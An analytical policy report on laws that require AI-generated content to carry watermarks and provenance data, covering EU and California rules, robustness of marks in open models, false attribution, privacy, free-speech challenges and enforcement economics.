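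The developer keeps the original last layer private and uses it for detection. For each token in a text, the detector compares the probability p that the marked model gives it with the probability q that the original model gives it. The text's score is the average of ln(p/q). A token with a probability of 30% in the marked model and 20% in the original contributes ln(1.5), or about 0.41, while one that fell from 20% to 15% contributes about −0.29. Marked text contains more tokens whose probability rose.

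Bakshi and colleagues tested 200-token continuations of news text from two open models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found more than 99% of the marked passages. After another AI model paraphrased the passages, the detector still found 91% of those from one model and 79% from the other. Storing the weights at lower precision made almost no difference, but further training to follow instructions made detection less reliable. After that training, the detector still found all the news-style text from one of the models but only about 70% of its answers to instructions, which are what most people want from a chatbot.

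Other results vary. OpenMarkX also builds the mark in by training. At a more lenient false-positive rate of 5%, its detection rate fell to 70% after a little further training and to 37% after five times as much. The best older method in the same test fell to 48% and then 23%. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a text mark that is very robust to editing and to changes to the weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first such mark designed to survive merging, and tests it over several rounds with several retrained models. Each project chose its own tests, so the figures are not directly comparable. Together, the results suggest that built-in marks for text now survive much routine handling but still weaken when people retrain the model.

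OpenStamp's scores on unmarked text vary with the source, so a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on news may give a different rate on student essays. OpenStamp also does not work for models whose original weights are already public, because anyone could compare the original and marked weights and find the mark. A rule requiring built-in marks could therefore apply only to future releases, while existing models would remain available, and probably useful to forgers, for years.

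California's law does not cover text, so most of this research is relevant mainly to the EU. For images, OpenMarkX demonstrates compatible methods, but there is less evidence on how well such marks last. A legislature could reasonably require developers to release image models with marking switched on, but requiring the mark to survive everything users do to the model would amount to banning open weights.

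### Licences, hosts and exemptions

To close this gap, legislators can put duties on licensees, model-hosting sites, or both. California does both, and the licensing rule caused the larger public dispute.

The original rule, as National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) summarises it, gave a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer whose version no longer included the required marks. Early drafts of SB 1000 kept this duty but shortened the period to 72 hours. Hugging Face, Mozilla, the image-model company Black Forest Labs and Microsoft-owned GitHub objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that developers rely on this when they build on one another's work. They preferred the approach of the EU code, which accepts a notice to downstream users in the documentation.

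In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026), Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, rejected the argument. He wrote that none of the widely used AI systems was open source anyway. Permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add their own terms. The GPL, which requires people who share modified software to keep it open, already ends the rights of anyone who breaks its terms. Under the GPL, people who cannot comply with both the licence and the law must also stop distributing the software.

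The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) agreed with Kühn and asked the legislature to keep mandatory termination. Otherwise, it argued, a licensee could remove the marks and carry on indefinitely without consequence. Kühn is persuasive on whether a licence can contain such a term, but doesn't address the practical problem that ending a licence leaves the weights on the licensee's computer. The threat of termination therefore works only on businesses that somebody can find and sue.

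California's final law is a compromise. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a provider must tell licensees about their obligations when it grants the licence. Suppose a company then learns that an advertising firm has changed a video model it licenses from the company so that the output no longer carries marks. The company has 72 hours to end the licence or send the firm a notice. If it sends a notice, the firm has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the model, and to report what it did. If the firm does not report, or admits that it did neither, the company must report the firm to the state's Attorney General.

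The steps apply only when the provider actually knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules, and the statute explicitly does not require providers to monitor or investigate licensees. This spares a small developer from tracing thousands of anonymous downloads, but it also lets a provider avoid the steps by not looking for violations. In June, when the draft still required termination, the technology industry group TechNet complained that the bill made developers police other companies, and wanted the law to deal with licensees directly. The final text partly does so by requiring a licensee that receives a notice to act and report by its own deadline.

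The duty on hosts could affect open development more. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) bars sites that offer model weights or source code for download from "knowingly" making available a system that does not place the required disclosures. The rule applies to hosts of any size. When SB 1000 removed the size threshold for providers, it also extended the host rule from the models of a few large companies to almost any image, audio or video model that a Californian can download.

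*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* predicts that hosts will not assess each model carefully. They may instead filter uploads, block visitors from California, or accept weights only from people who declare that their models comply. A large company can easily make that declaration, but a student who has retrained a model for a class project may not know how and may decide not to publish it. The commentary also gives two possible readings of the clause that limits the duty to what is technically feasible. Because users can alter an open model, it may be impossible to give it a mark that is extraordinarily difficult to remove. In that case, either the duty no longer applies or publishing open weights becomes illegal in California.

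A sensible reading between the two would require a developer to do what is feasible, such as releasing the model with a working mark switched on, even though a determined user could remove it. The statute does not clearly say this, and the legislature could easily add a short clarification.

Exempting open models altogether would remove the burden, but commercial services could then avoid marking by building on an exempt model. A better exemption would cover people who only publish weights with marking switched on, and leave the full duty on anyone who uses those weights to run a public service. Hosts could act on reports about specific models. Neither this exemption nor the stricter rules would reach private use on a home computer.

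### California's rules for platforms and cameras

A mark can also disappear after a compliant generator has added it, and California has spread its duties along the route that a file takes:

| Who must act | From | Main duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites offering models for download | January 2027 | Not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required marking | Applies only to what the site knows |
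| Social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with over 2 million monthly users | January 2027 | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | Does not apply to files without such data |
| Makers of phones, cameras and voice recorders | January 2028 | Offer hidden marks and add them by default | Applies only to devices first produced for sale from that date |

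The platform rule addresses the most common failure auditors found in September 2026, which was that platforms did not label files that still carried readable marks. A platform must tell users whether provenance data is available, whether it is digitally signed, and which AI system or device made the content. It must also let users inspect the details on the platform, through a link, or by downloading a copy with the data attached.

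California's rule for platforms covers only data that follows a widely adopted standard. If a company used only its own secret watermark, platforms might not have to read any of its marks. This is one reason SB 1000 now requires providers' marks to work with recognised standards. Unlike China's rules, California's do not require platforms to look for other traces of AI in unmarked files. This avoids falsely accusing photographers of using AI, but fakes from models that don't mark their output go unflagged.

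WITNESS also found, in its review of records circulating on major platforms, that crops and format changes were among the most common causes of lost provenance information, because they broke the signed record and no new one replaced it. WITNESS asked the legislature to require a replacement record, linked to the original, whenever a provider's AI system makes or enables such an edit. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, does not include this requirement. It exempts minor edits from the duty to add a mark and has no provision for marks that those edits destroy.

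### Marking genuine recordings at the camera

An alternative is to mark what cameras record. A camera can sign each photograph when it is taken, so anyone can later check which device made the file and whether it has changed. Unlike a forger, a news photographer benefits from the mark and will keep it. The method also works against open-weight models, foreign services and future tools, because it does not depend on any of them.

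California's device rule requires the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. Phones count as capture devices, so the rule could eventually reach most of the photographs people take. But older photographs will never carry this information, and if owners replace a quarter of all devices each year, starting with the oldest, about half of devices will still lack the feature at the start of 2030.

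A signature proves that a device recorded something, but not that the scene was what it seemed. A camera can sign a photograph of a screen that shows an AI image, or of actors staging an arrest. The signature also doesn't prove that the caption is accurate. It still leaves courts and newsrooms with less to investigate, because they can concentrate on what was in front of the lens instead of whether a camera was there at all.

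Camera marks also change what people should conclude from an unmarked picture. As in the earlier formula for unmarked images, a is the share of images that are AI-made and c the share of those with a readable AI mark. Let k be the share of genuine images with a readable camera mark. If no image carries a false mark, the chance that an image with neither mark is AI-made is

a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − k)].

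With a at 30% and c at 90%, the chance depends heavily on k:

| Genuine images with a readable camera mark | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made |
|---|---|
| none | 4% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 30% |

In the last row, nine out of ten images carry a useful mark, but an unmarked image is as likely to be AI-made as it would be if no images were marked. This harms people whose genuine recordings have no mark, such as a witness to police violence who has an old phone or who switched marking off for safety. Such recordings may matter more to the public than most signed ones. Platforms that display camera marks should therefore describe unmarked content as unknown, not suspicious.

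The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that a genuine image can pass through an AI system almost unchanged and come out with an AI mark. Someone could use that mark to discredit a real photograph. California's requirement to disclose whether a system created or altered the content helps a little, because the correct disclosure would be "altered". A photographer who has kept the signed original can rebut the claim much more effectively.

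### Foreign providers

Both the EU and California apply their duties to companies based elsewhere. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU if they offer their systems there or if people use the output there, and California's law covers any system publicly accessible in the state. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Senator Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the legislation. California had moved its starting date from January to August 2026 to match the EU's.

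A large international company often finds one worldwide marking system simpler than several regional ones. A law can then affect people far outside its territory, as with Claude's text watermark. Some companies do limit marking by region. OpenAI, for example, marks text by default only in the EU.

Small foreign services, such as many of the own-brand apps that seldom marked their images in the 2025 audit, are harder to reach. An authority can write to them, but a fine has little effect on a company with no staff or property in the territory. Pressure on app stores and hosting sites may work better, because they have something to lose. But a service removed from an app store still has its website, and a blocked model can reappear on a host in another country.

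A foreign government will not mark its propaganda to comply with these laws. If it runs its own model, platforms have to rely on other evidence, such as networks of accounts that post the same material at the same time.

Content from foreign companies that do mark their output is easier to deal with. The Chinese generator Kling already writes what appears to be China's compulsory label into its files, but Western platforms mostly ignored it in September. California's platform rule could change that in January if the Chinese format counts as a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. There is a good argument that it does, because it is a national standard that China's whole AI industry has to use.

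## Costs to writers and users: false attribution, privacy and compelled speech

People who want to deceive can often evade marking, and a commentator at CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, cites the "hopeless history" of compulsory spam labels as a precedent. Much of the burden therefore falls on people who deceive nobody, such as a student who uses a chatbot to translate an essay or a witness whose phone digitally signs a recording.

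### A text mark shows involvement, not authorship

Anthropic states that a detected watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person spent months writing the original. The mark doesn't show who had the ideas, which is what a teacher or editor usually wants to know.

A watermark doesn't show that anyone broke a disclosure rule either. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the EU's AI Act requires publishers to visibly label AI-generated text only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, they don't need a label if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets both conditions can lawfully publish an unlabelled article even if a detector finds a watermark in it.

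Detectors also flag some texts written without AI. Suppose a university checks one million texts, of which 100,000 carry a mark. The detector finds 39% of the marked texts, the rate measured earlier for 200-token passages, and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 39,000 texts and wrongly flags 9,000 of the 900,000 unmarked ones, so about 19% of its 48,000 flags are wrong.

In general, if m is the share of texts with a mark, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

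f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + dm].

The result depends heavily on how common marked texts are:

| Texts with a mark | Correct flags per million texts | Wrong flags per million texts | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,900 | 9,900 | 72% |
| 10% | 39,000 | 9,000 | 19% |
| 50% | 195,000 | 5,000 | 2.5% |

A flag is therefore least trustworthy where few people use the model. A clean result is also weak evidence. In the 10% case, it only lowers the chance that a text is marked from 10% to 6.4%.

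These figures count a flagged translation as correct, because the model was involved. If 30% of the marked texts were translations or heavy edits of human work, 11,700 of the 39,000 correct flags would fall on people who wrote the original. Anyone who took a flag as proof of AI authorship would then be wrong 43% of the time. Repeated checks also raise a writer's risk of being falsely flagged. A student who never uses AI and submits 40 essays has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

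A stricter threshold can greatly reduce the share of flags that are wrong. If it cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and detection fell to 20% (an invented figure), the university would get 20,000 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so about 4% would be wrong. Missing more marked essays seems acceptable when a wrong flag can lead to a disciplinary hearing.

### Non-native speakers

The best-known evidence of unfairness to non-native speakers concerns classifiers, which judge style rather than check for a watermark. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which seven popular classifiers wrongly attributed to AI more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Turnitin responded that its own classifier treated the two groups significantly differently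 only on texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 classifiers on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the study treats as human-written, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections by a native-speaking editor made some classifiers more likely to label the text AI-generated and others less likely. The results show that many classifiers are unreliable on this kind of writing, but the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show how much worse the classifiers perform on non-native authors' work.

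Watermark detectors don't share this fault. If the provider has set the threshold properly, people who write without AI should face the same small risk of being falsely flagged, whether or not their English is fluent. The risk grows when a writer uses AI for help that the rules allow. In the classifier study, having ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of non-native speakers' essays made a false flag less likely, but the same help from a watermarked model would make a flag more likely.

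*Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a class whose teacher permits AI to correct spelling and grammar. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of human essays, the detector flagged 4% of the untouched essays and 25.5% of the corrected ones. The model changed more words in essays by non-native speakers, which left stronger watermarks in them. The researchers then reset the threshold to flag 5% of corrected essays, using a sample mostly by native speakers, but the detector still flagged about 12% to 13% of non-native speakers who had followed the rules. The main results come from a small model and a watermark other than SynthID-Text, so Claude's rates may differ. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave little or no detectable signal, but there are no published figures to check that against.

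Xie and colleagues propose comparing each essay with earlier ones that followed the same rules. With 99 such essays and a 5% limit, the teacher would flag a new essay only if at most four of the 99 had a mark at least as strong. Giving more weight to scores typical of non-native speakers cut false flags for that group to between 6% and 10%, and the method still caught at least 99% of essays that AI had been told to expand. However, the teacher needs a numerical score from the detector and information on which students are non-native speakers. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) warn that sorting people into groups this way creates its own privacy problem.

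Detection also varies between languages. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested six text watermarks in eleven languages. SynthID-Text was among the most consistent across languages, but its average detection rate still ranged from 60% to 94% across three chatbot-style models, and its rate in each model's worst language ranged from 42% to 79%. Low detection in a language means fewer accusations against its writers but less protection for its readers. For speech, *Who Gets Flagged?* cites a benchmark in which some alterations to recordings caused more false positives for women's voices than for men's. Neither the EU's nor China's rules require providers to compare error rates across such groups, and adding that requirement would be a modest change.

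### How much of this comes from the mandate?

False attribution also arises under voluntary marking. Translations by Gemini, for example, have carried the same ambiguity since 2024. A mandate makes the problem larger because writers can no longer choose an equally good unmarked tool, and institutions have more reason to rely on detectors. But a mandate could also prevent some false accusations if schools replaced poor classifiers with well-calibrated watermark detectors.

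Some of these problems come from how providers choose to comply. The AI Act exempts standard editing, so a company that marks every correction does more than the law requires. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) describes a system in which a provider writes rules in ordinary language, such as "do not watermark low-risk editing", and the software chooses which watermark, if any, to use for each request. A student could try to pass off ghostwriting as editing, so the software would have to judge how much the model changed the text.

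Detector developers can reduce the harm with almost no effort by reporting that a model probably supplied many of the words, instead of calling the text "AI-generated". Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* argues that a yes-or-no label puts non-native speakers and some disabled people in the same category as people who misuse AI. Better wording answers part of that objection, but these writers would still have to explain a legitimate use of AI that others can keep private.

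### How a mark could identify a user

One way a watermark can identify a user is by carrying an account number. Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number, and Google's image watermark carries 136. Text watermarks can carry messages too. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which improves one such method, notes that a service might embed user identifiers to investigate misuse, and advises anonymising or encrypting them.

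The second way requires no message in the text. A provider can give every customer a different secret key, then run the detector with each key to see which one matches. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tried this with 12 text and image watermarks that signal only their own presence. With 16 accounts, every method traced at least 96% of outputs to the right account.

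Searching among millions of accounts would be much harder. At the 1% false-positive rate that Aremu and colleagues allowed each key, a search through a million keys would produce about 10,000 chance matches. A provider would need a far stricter threshold and probably longer texts. But an employer or a police force looking for the source of a leak may have only a dozen suspects, which is close to the situation in the experiment.

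Outsiders without keys can sometimes learn to recognise an account too. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 4,000 texts from each of 16 accounts, all watermarked with an older method than SynthID-Text. It matched new texts to the right account 73% of the time, compared with 6% by guessing. Few people publish thousands of texts under a known name, so this is unlikely to affect most users. When all the accounts shared one key, accuracy fell to near chance, so the simplest protection is to use one key for everyone.

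Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor the key contains anything that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message either. But Nemecek and colleagues point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that nobody outside a company can tell from the text whether it uses one key or many. Confirming such a promise would therefore take an audit of the keys. Anthropic lists law enforcement among the groups eligible for its detector. If all users share a key, the police can learn that Claude was probably involved in a text, but not which user prompted it.

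### Legal limits on identifying marks

None of the EU or US rules described here requires a mark to name the user. California's rule comes closest because it requires the hidden disclosure to include a unique identifier. A provider that records which account received each identifier could trace an image to a customer.

The statute, as CalMatters reproduces it, limits how the public checking tool and its provider may handle personal information. The tool may reveal such information only if the person has expressly consented, after a warning that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation. The provider may not keep or share personal information from people who use the tool, or from the files they check, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the statute. It also may not require more personal information than that as a condition of using its AI system.

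These protections are useful against strangers, but most apply to the checking tool. Read literally, they don't forbid a provider to keep a table linking identifiers to accounts, which a court could order it to hand over. The legislature could prevent this by requiring random identifiers that the provider does not link to accounts. Investigators would then lose a way to trace fraudsters and blackmailers, so a legislature might prefer to allow the link for a short period and require a court order to use it.

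The optional methods in the EU code raise a similar problem. CEPIC's *European AI Office Releases Code of Practice on Transparency* points out that fingerprinting and logging require a registry, which could become a searchable record of what people have made. In comments on a draft of the code, WITNESS (2026) asked that marks contain no personally identifiable information by default and that any user data be kept to a minimum. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies, but WITNESS considers it insufficient because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata.

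A company that marks its output voluntarily could secretly use a separate key for each user, and a law could forbid this practice, so a mandate is not the main source of the privacy risk. But a mandate without privacy rules would be worse than voluntary marking, because users would have fewer unmarked tools to turn to.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) presents a more radical design that does not try to identify individual texts. It uses a key to sort complete responses into "green" and "red". If a response is green, the user receives it. If it is red, the user receives it with probability e<sup>−ε</sup>, and otherwise the model generates another. The number ε limits how much any one text can reveal.

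Suppose that half of all possible responses are green and ε is 1. The software keeps only 37% of the red responses, so about 73% of marked texts are green, compared with 50% of unmarked ones. If one student in ten uses the model, finding that an essay is green raises the chance that its author used the model from 10% to only 14%. But a university with 10,000 essays, 55% of them green, could estimate that about 22% came from the model, which is (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50).

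When Han and Hashimoto tested the method on only 100 essays with ε set to 2, the typical error was about 11 percentage points. With ε set to 1, the model also had to generate about 1.5 responses for each one it delivered. The method suits researchers who want to know how much AI text is in circulation, but it would probably not satisfy the AI Act's detectability requirement.

### Journalists, witnesses and dissidents

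Signed metadata is a risk even to people who don't use AI. Techdirt's article, which RightsTech excerpted, gives the example of a documentary filmmaker who records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The file's metadata might reveal who she is. The marks that California will require from cameras and phones give the device's model but not its owner's name. But if five people were in the room and only she had that model of phone, her employer could identify her from the mark.

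WITNESS examined such cases in a report on Content Credentials and surveillance. According to Mondaq's *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, the report cast doubt on the assumption that provenance rules are always beneficial. A government could also combine records from several files to track one person's activity, or treat the use of a foreign AI system as suspicious in itself.

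WITNESS helped draft the EU code and calls the final version real progress, although it thinks the code does too little for human rights defenders, journalists and others who document abuses. To reduce the danger, it would keep marking but remove personal details by default and control who can obtain them. A newsroom could also check the signed original privately and publish a copy signed in its own name. Readers would then have to trust the newsroom, as they do when it quotes an anonymous source.

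The filmmaker's risk exists wherever camera makers voluntarily add Content Credentials, but a rule requiring them to be on by default will also affect people who have never heard of them. The setting should therefore be easy to turn off.

### Does a marking duty compel speech?

Unlike false attribution and loss of privacy, compelled speech arises only from a mandate. The First Amendment restrains government, not private companies, so an American whose text Claude marks because of European law has no First Amendment claim against Anthropic. A compelled-speech challenge in the US would most naturally target California's statute.

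Opponents of the statute argue that freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent. When the state orders a company to attach its name, the time and the words "created by AI" to a picture, it forces the company to make a statement. If the picture is a user's satire or art, the state also attaches a message to the user's expression. Courts have not settled how far AI output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech.

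Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a law compels a particular message, so the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. They are more lenient with factual disclosures in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" terms to say that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under that standard, a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule reasonably serves an interest such as preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

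Two later cases show when the lenient standard applies. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California rule requiring pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion to post a notice about state-funded abortions, because the notice concerned services the clinics did not offer. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld labels naming the country where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, even though the labels were not meant to correct a deception. An AI mark resembles the meat label because both identify where a product came from.

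The comparison works well for a provider describing its own system, but less well for the user. *Zauderer* concerned advertising, and a satirical video is not an advertisement. A visible label can change how such a video works. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk shared in July 2024, later challenged a California law on deceptive election content that required a label on satire. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, finding that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen and obscure the joke. The same judge struck the law down in August 2025.

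Rulings on platforms also distinguish facts from opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to take positions on contested questions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its feeds as expression, but indicated that courts should ask whether a disclosure duty unduly burdens that expression. Telling viewers that a file contains a signed record from a named AI system requires much less judgement than deciding whether a post is disinformation.

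None of these cases concerned a hidden mark. Such a mark leaves the picture looking the same, contains only a few facts about the provider's own product and costs little to add, so a law requiring it has a good chance of being upheld under the lenient standard. A compulsory text watermark would be harder to defend in an American court, because the mark consists of word choices. The state could answer that in the non-distortionary setting the key only replaces one source of randomness with another. California has dropped the duty to offer a visible label and left text out, keeping the parts of its law that are easiest to defend.

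### Federal attempts to override state laws

Even a state law that satisfies the First Amendment can be pre-empted, meaning that federal law overrides it. X sued over another California election law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content. X argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but a federal court struck down much of it in 2025 because of pre-emption, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The relevant federal statute, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

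Platforms could cite that ruling against California's rules for them, though it doesn't threaten laws requiring providers to mark their own output. The state can reply that the platform rules only require a platform to detect and show data already in a file, not to judge whether the content is deceptive or remove it.

Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. According to Pillsbury, it directs federal agencies to identify state laws that obstruct innovation or conflict with federal policy, and to challenge them, in court if necessary. The order also requires a list of laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in breach of the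 First Amendment. Opponents of California's marking duty could try to argue that it is one of those laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. California's marking duty took effect despite the order, and the state has since extended it. Barnes & Thornburg noted in August that no general federal rule requires companies to disclose that ordinary content is AI-generated, although federal law prohibits deceptive uses such as fake reviews. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, marking in the United States would depend on companies' choices and on how far they apply their European systems worldwide. A federal minimum could instead give providers one set of rules and include the privacy limits that California's law lacks.

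## Fines and the problem of proving a breach

A duty to mark changes what companies do only if ignoring it is likely to cost them more than it brings in. That depends on the size of the penalty and whether an authority can prove the breach. A generator that adds no marks is fairly easy to catch, but proving that a weak watermark breaks the law is much harder.

### The penalties

In the EU, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds €500 million. According to Jarovsky, the limit for small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and small mid-caps (the next size up) is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 if it counts as small, but up to €15 million if it doesn't, for example because it belongs to a large group.

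Read literally, this rule sets the maximum fine at zero for a start-up with no turnover. The 2025 audit found that services built on other companies' models were the least likely to mark their images. Many of these services are small, so fines are weakest against the group that complied least. Authorities will need orders as well as fines to deal with these providers.

A heavier penalty applies to some of the most harmful tools. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. If an app undresses people in photographs and also leaves out the marks, an authority should enforce the ban first.

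California's penalty is a flat $5,000 per violation, regardless of the company's size. Each day of a continuing breach counts separately, so a provider that leaves out marks for a year would owe $1,825,000. Under the text of SB 1000 that CalMatters reproduces, only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, and they recover their legal costs if they win. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the earlier version also gave private individuals no right to sue.

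The statute doesn't make clear how many violations a provider commits in a day. The daily rule suggests one, but an enforcer could argue that every unmarked file is a violation. A thousand unmarked videos in one day would then bring a fine of $5 million instead of $5,000. The daily rule covers providers, large platforms and device makers, but not sites that host models for download. Such a site is liable for each violation, but an enforcer would have to argue that leaving a model online for a month is more than one violation.

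SB 1000 added a penalty of $50,000 a day for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology. Assistive technology is exempt until 2029, so a provider might otherwise claim the exemption for an ordinary image generator.

It is less clear whether a court can order a Californian provider to start marking. Morgan Lewis read the earlier text as allowing such orders generally, while TechInformed read it as allowing them only against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence. The penalty section in SB 1000 doesn't mention court orders. The Attorney General might still get one under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

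California once considered much larger fines. A 2024 bill that was never enacted would have capped them at the greater of $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue (LegiScan, *CA AB3211*). A company with revenue of $2 billion would have risked a fine of up to $100 million.

China's labelling measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws. Regulators there have mostly ordered corrections, removed apps and made platforms close accounts. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for breaches such as failing to tell users that a service relies on generative AI. Fines can begin only after a grace period of at least a year.

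| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, large companies | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The AI Office or a national authority |
| EU, small companies and small mid-caps | €15 million or 3%, whichever is lower | The AI Office or a national authority |
| California | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsels |
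| California, false claim to be assistive technology | $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | The same public enforcers |
| China | No separate fine; other laws apply | The internet regulator and other agencies |
| South Korea | 30 million won | The national government |

### Who is ready to enforce the EU duty

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, but the Polish authority supervises a picture app that a Warsaw firm builds on OpenAI's model. Enforcing the duty therefore depends on each of the 27 EU countries having an authority with staff and legal powers.

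Many member states were late in designating their authorities. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a paper on the Polish model by the think tank interface, reports that only nine had officially done so by early 2026, with ten more in the process. The number has probably risen since. Even a designated authority may still lack inspectors or a national law that lets it impose fines.

Poland shows how long the remaining steps can take. Its parliament passed a law on AI systems on 3 July 2026. The law, published in Dziennik Ustaw, makes the new Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence the country's market surveillance authority. Most of the law took effect on 11 August, but Poland 24's *Poland's new AI enforcement powers take effect* (2026) reports that the rules on inspections, investigations and penalties started only on 28 October. For almost three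 months after the EU duty began, the commission could not use these powers against a company that launched an image generator that did not mark its output.

Anyone eligible to complain about a suspected breach could do so from 28 October, although the online form wasn't ready then. The commission, known by its Polish initials KRiBSI, has since held its first meeting and launched its electronic services. 凤凰网科技 calls it the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, though that depends on the definition, since nine countries had designated authorities months earlier.

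The Polish commission has other priorities besides marking. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reports that Pamela Krzypkowska, whom the lower house chose in September to head the commission, pending Senate approval, wanted the labelling of deepfakes to be one of the first inspection topics. A few days earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), she had named workplace emotion recognition and "undressing" apps as the first targets. Inspectors examining deepfakes online would probably start by checking for visible labels, whose absence anyone can notice, and might never assess the quality of a provider's watermark.

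The law also lets the Polish commission reduce a penalty if a company reports its own mistake or cooperates, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026). This is useful for watermarks, because a provider may be the only one to notice that a software update has switched them off.

### When a fine deters

Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, so its maximum EU fine is €60 million. Leaving marks off protects €100 million of revenue a year, because some customers would otherwise move to a rival. (The revenue figures are invented.) Even if the authority imposed the maximum fine every year, the provider would be €40 million a year better off without marks. If the chance of that fine were one in four each year, the expected fine would be €15 million and the provider would be €85 million better off on average.

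This calculation counts all the protected revenue as gain. If serving those customers costs half of what they pay, the provider gains only €50 million, and a €60 million fine would be enough to outweigh that gain if the chance of being fined exceeded 83%.

Other measures raise the cost of getting caught. An authority could impose a second fine if it can treat continued non-compliance as a new breach. It could also order the provider to start marking, which would end the gain, or to withdraw the product. The table uses the full €100 million again and is based on a product that earns €600 million a year in the EU.

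| What happens if the authority catches the provider | Cost to the provider | Chance of getting caught that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum fine | €60 million | Even 100% is too low |
| Two maximum fines within the year | €120 million | above 83% |
| One fine, and an order to mark after three months | €135 million | above 74% |
| One fine, and withdrawal for three months | €210 million | above 48% |
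| One fine, and withdrawal for a year | €660 million | above 15% |

In the third row, the provider pays €60 million and loses the €75 million it would have protected in the remaining nine months. A quick order to comply can therefore achieve more than a second fine. If the same order came after nine months, the total cost would be only €85 million, and the provider would still gain by leaving the marks off.

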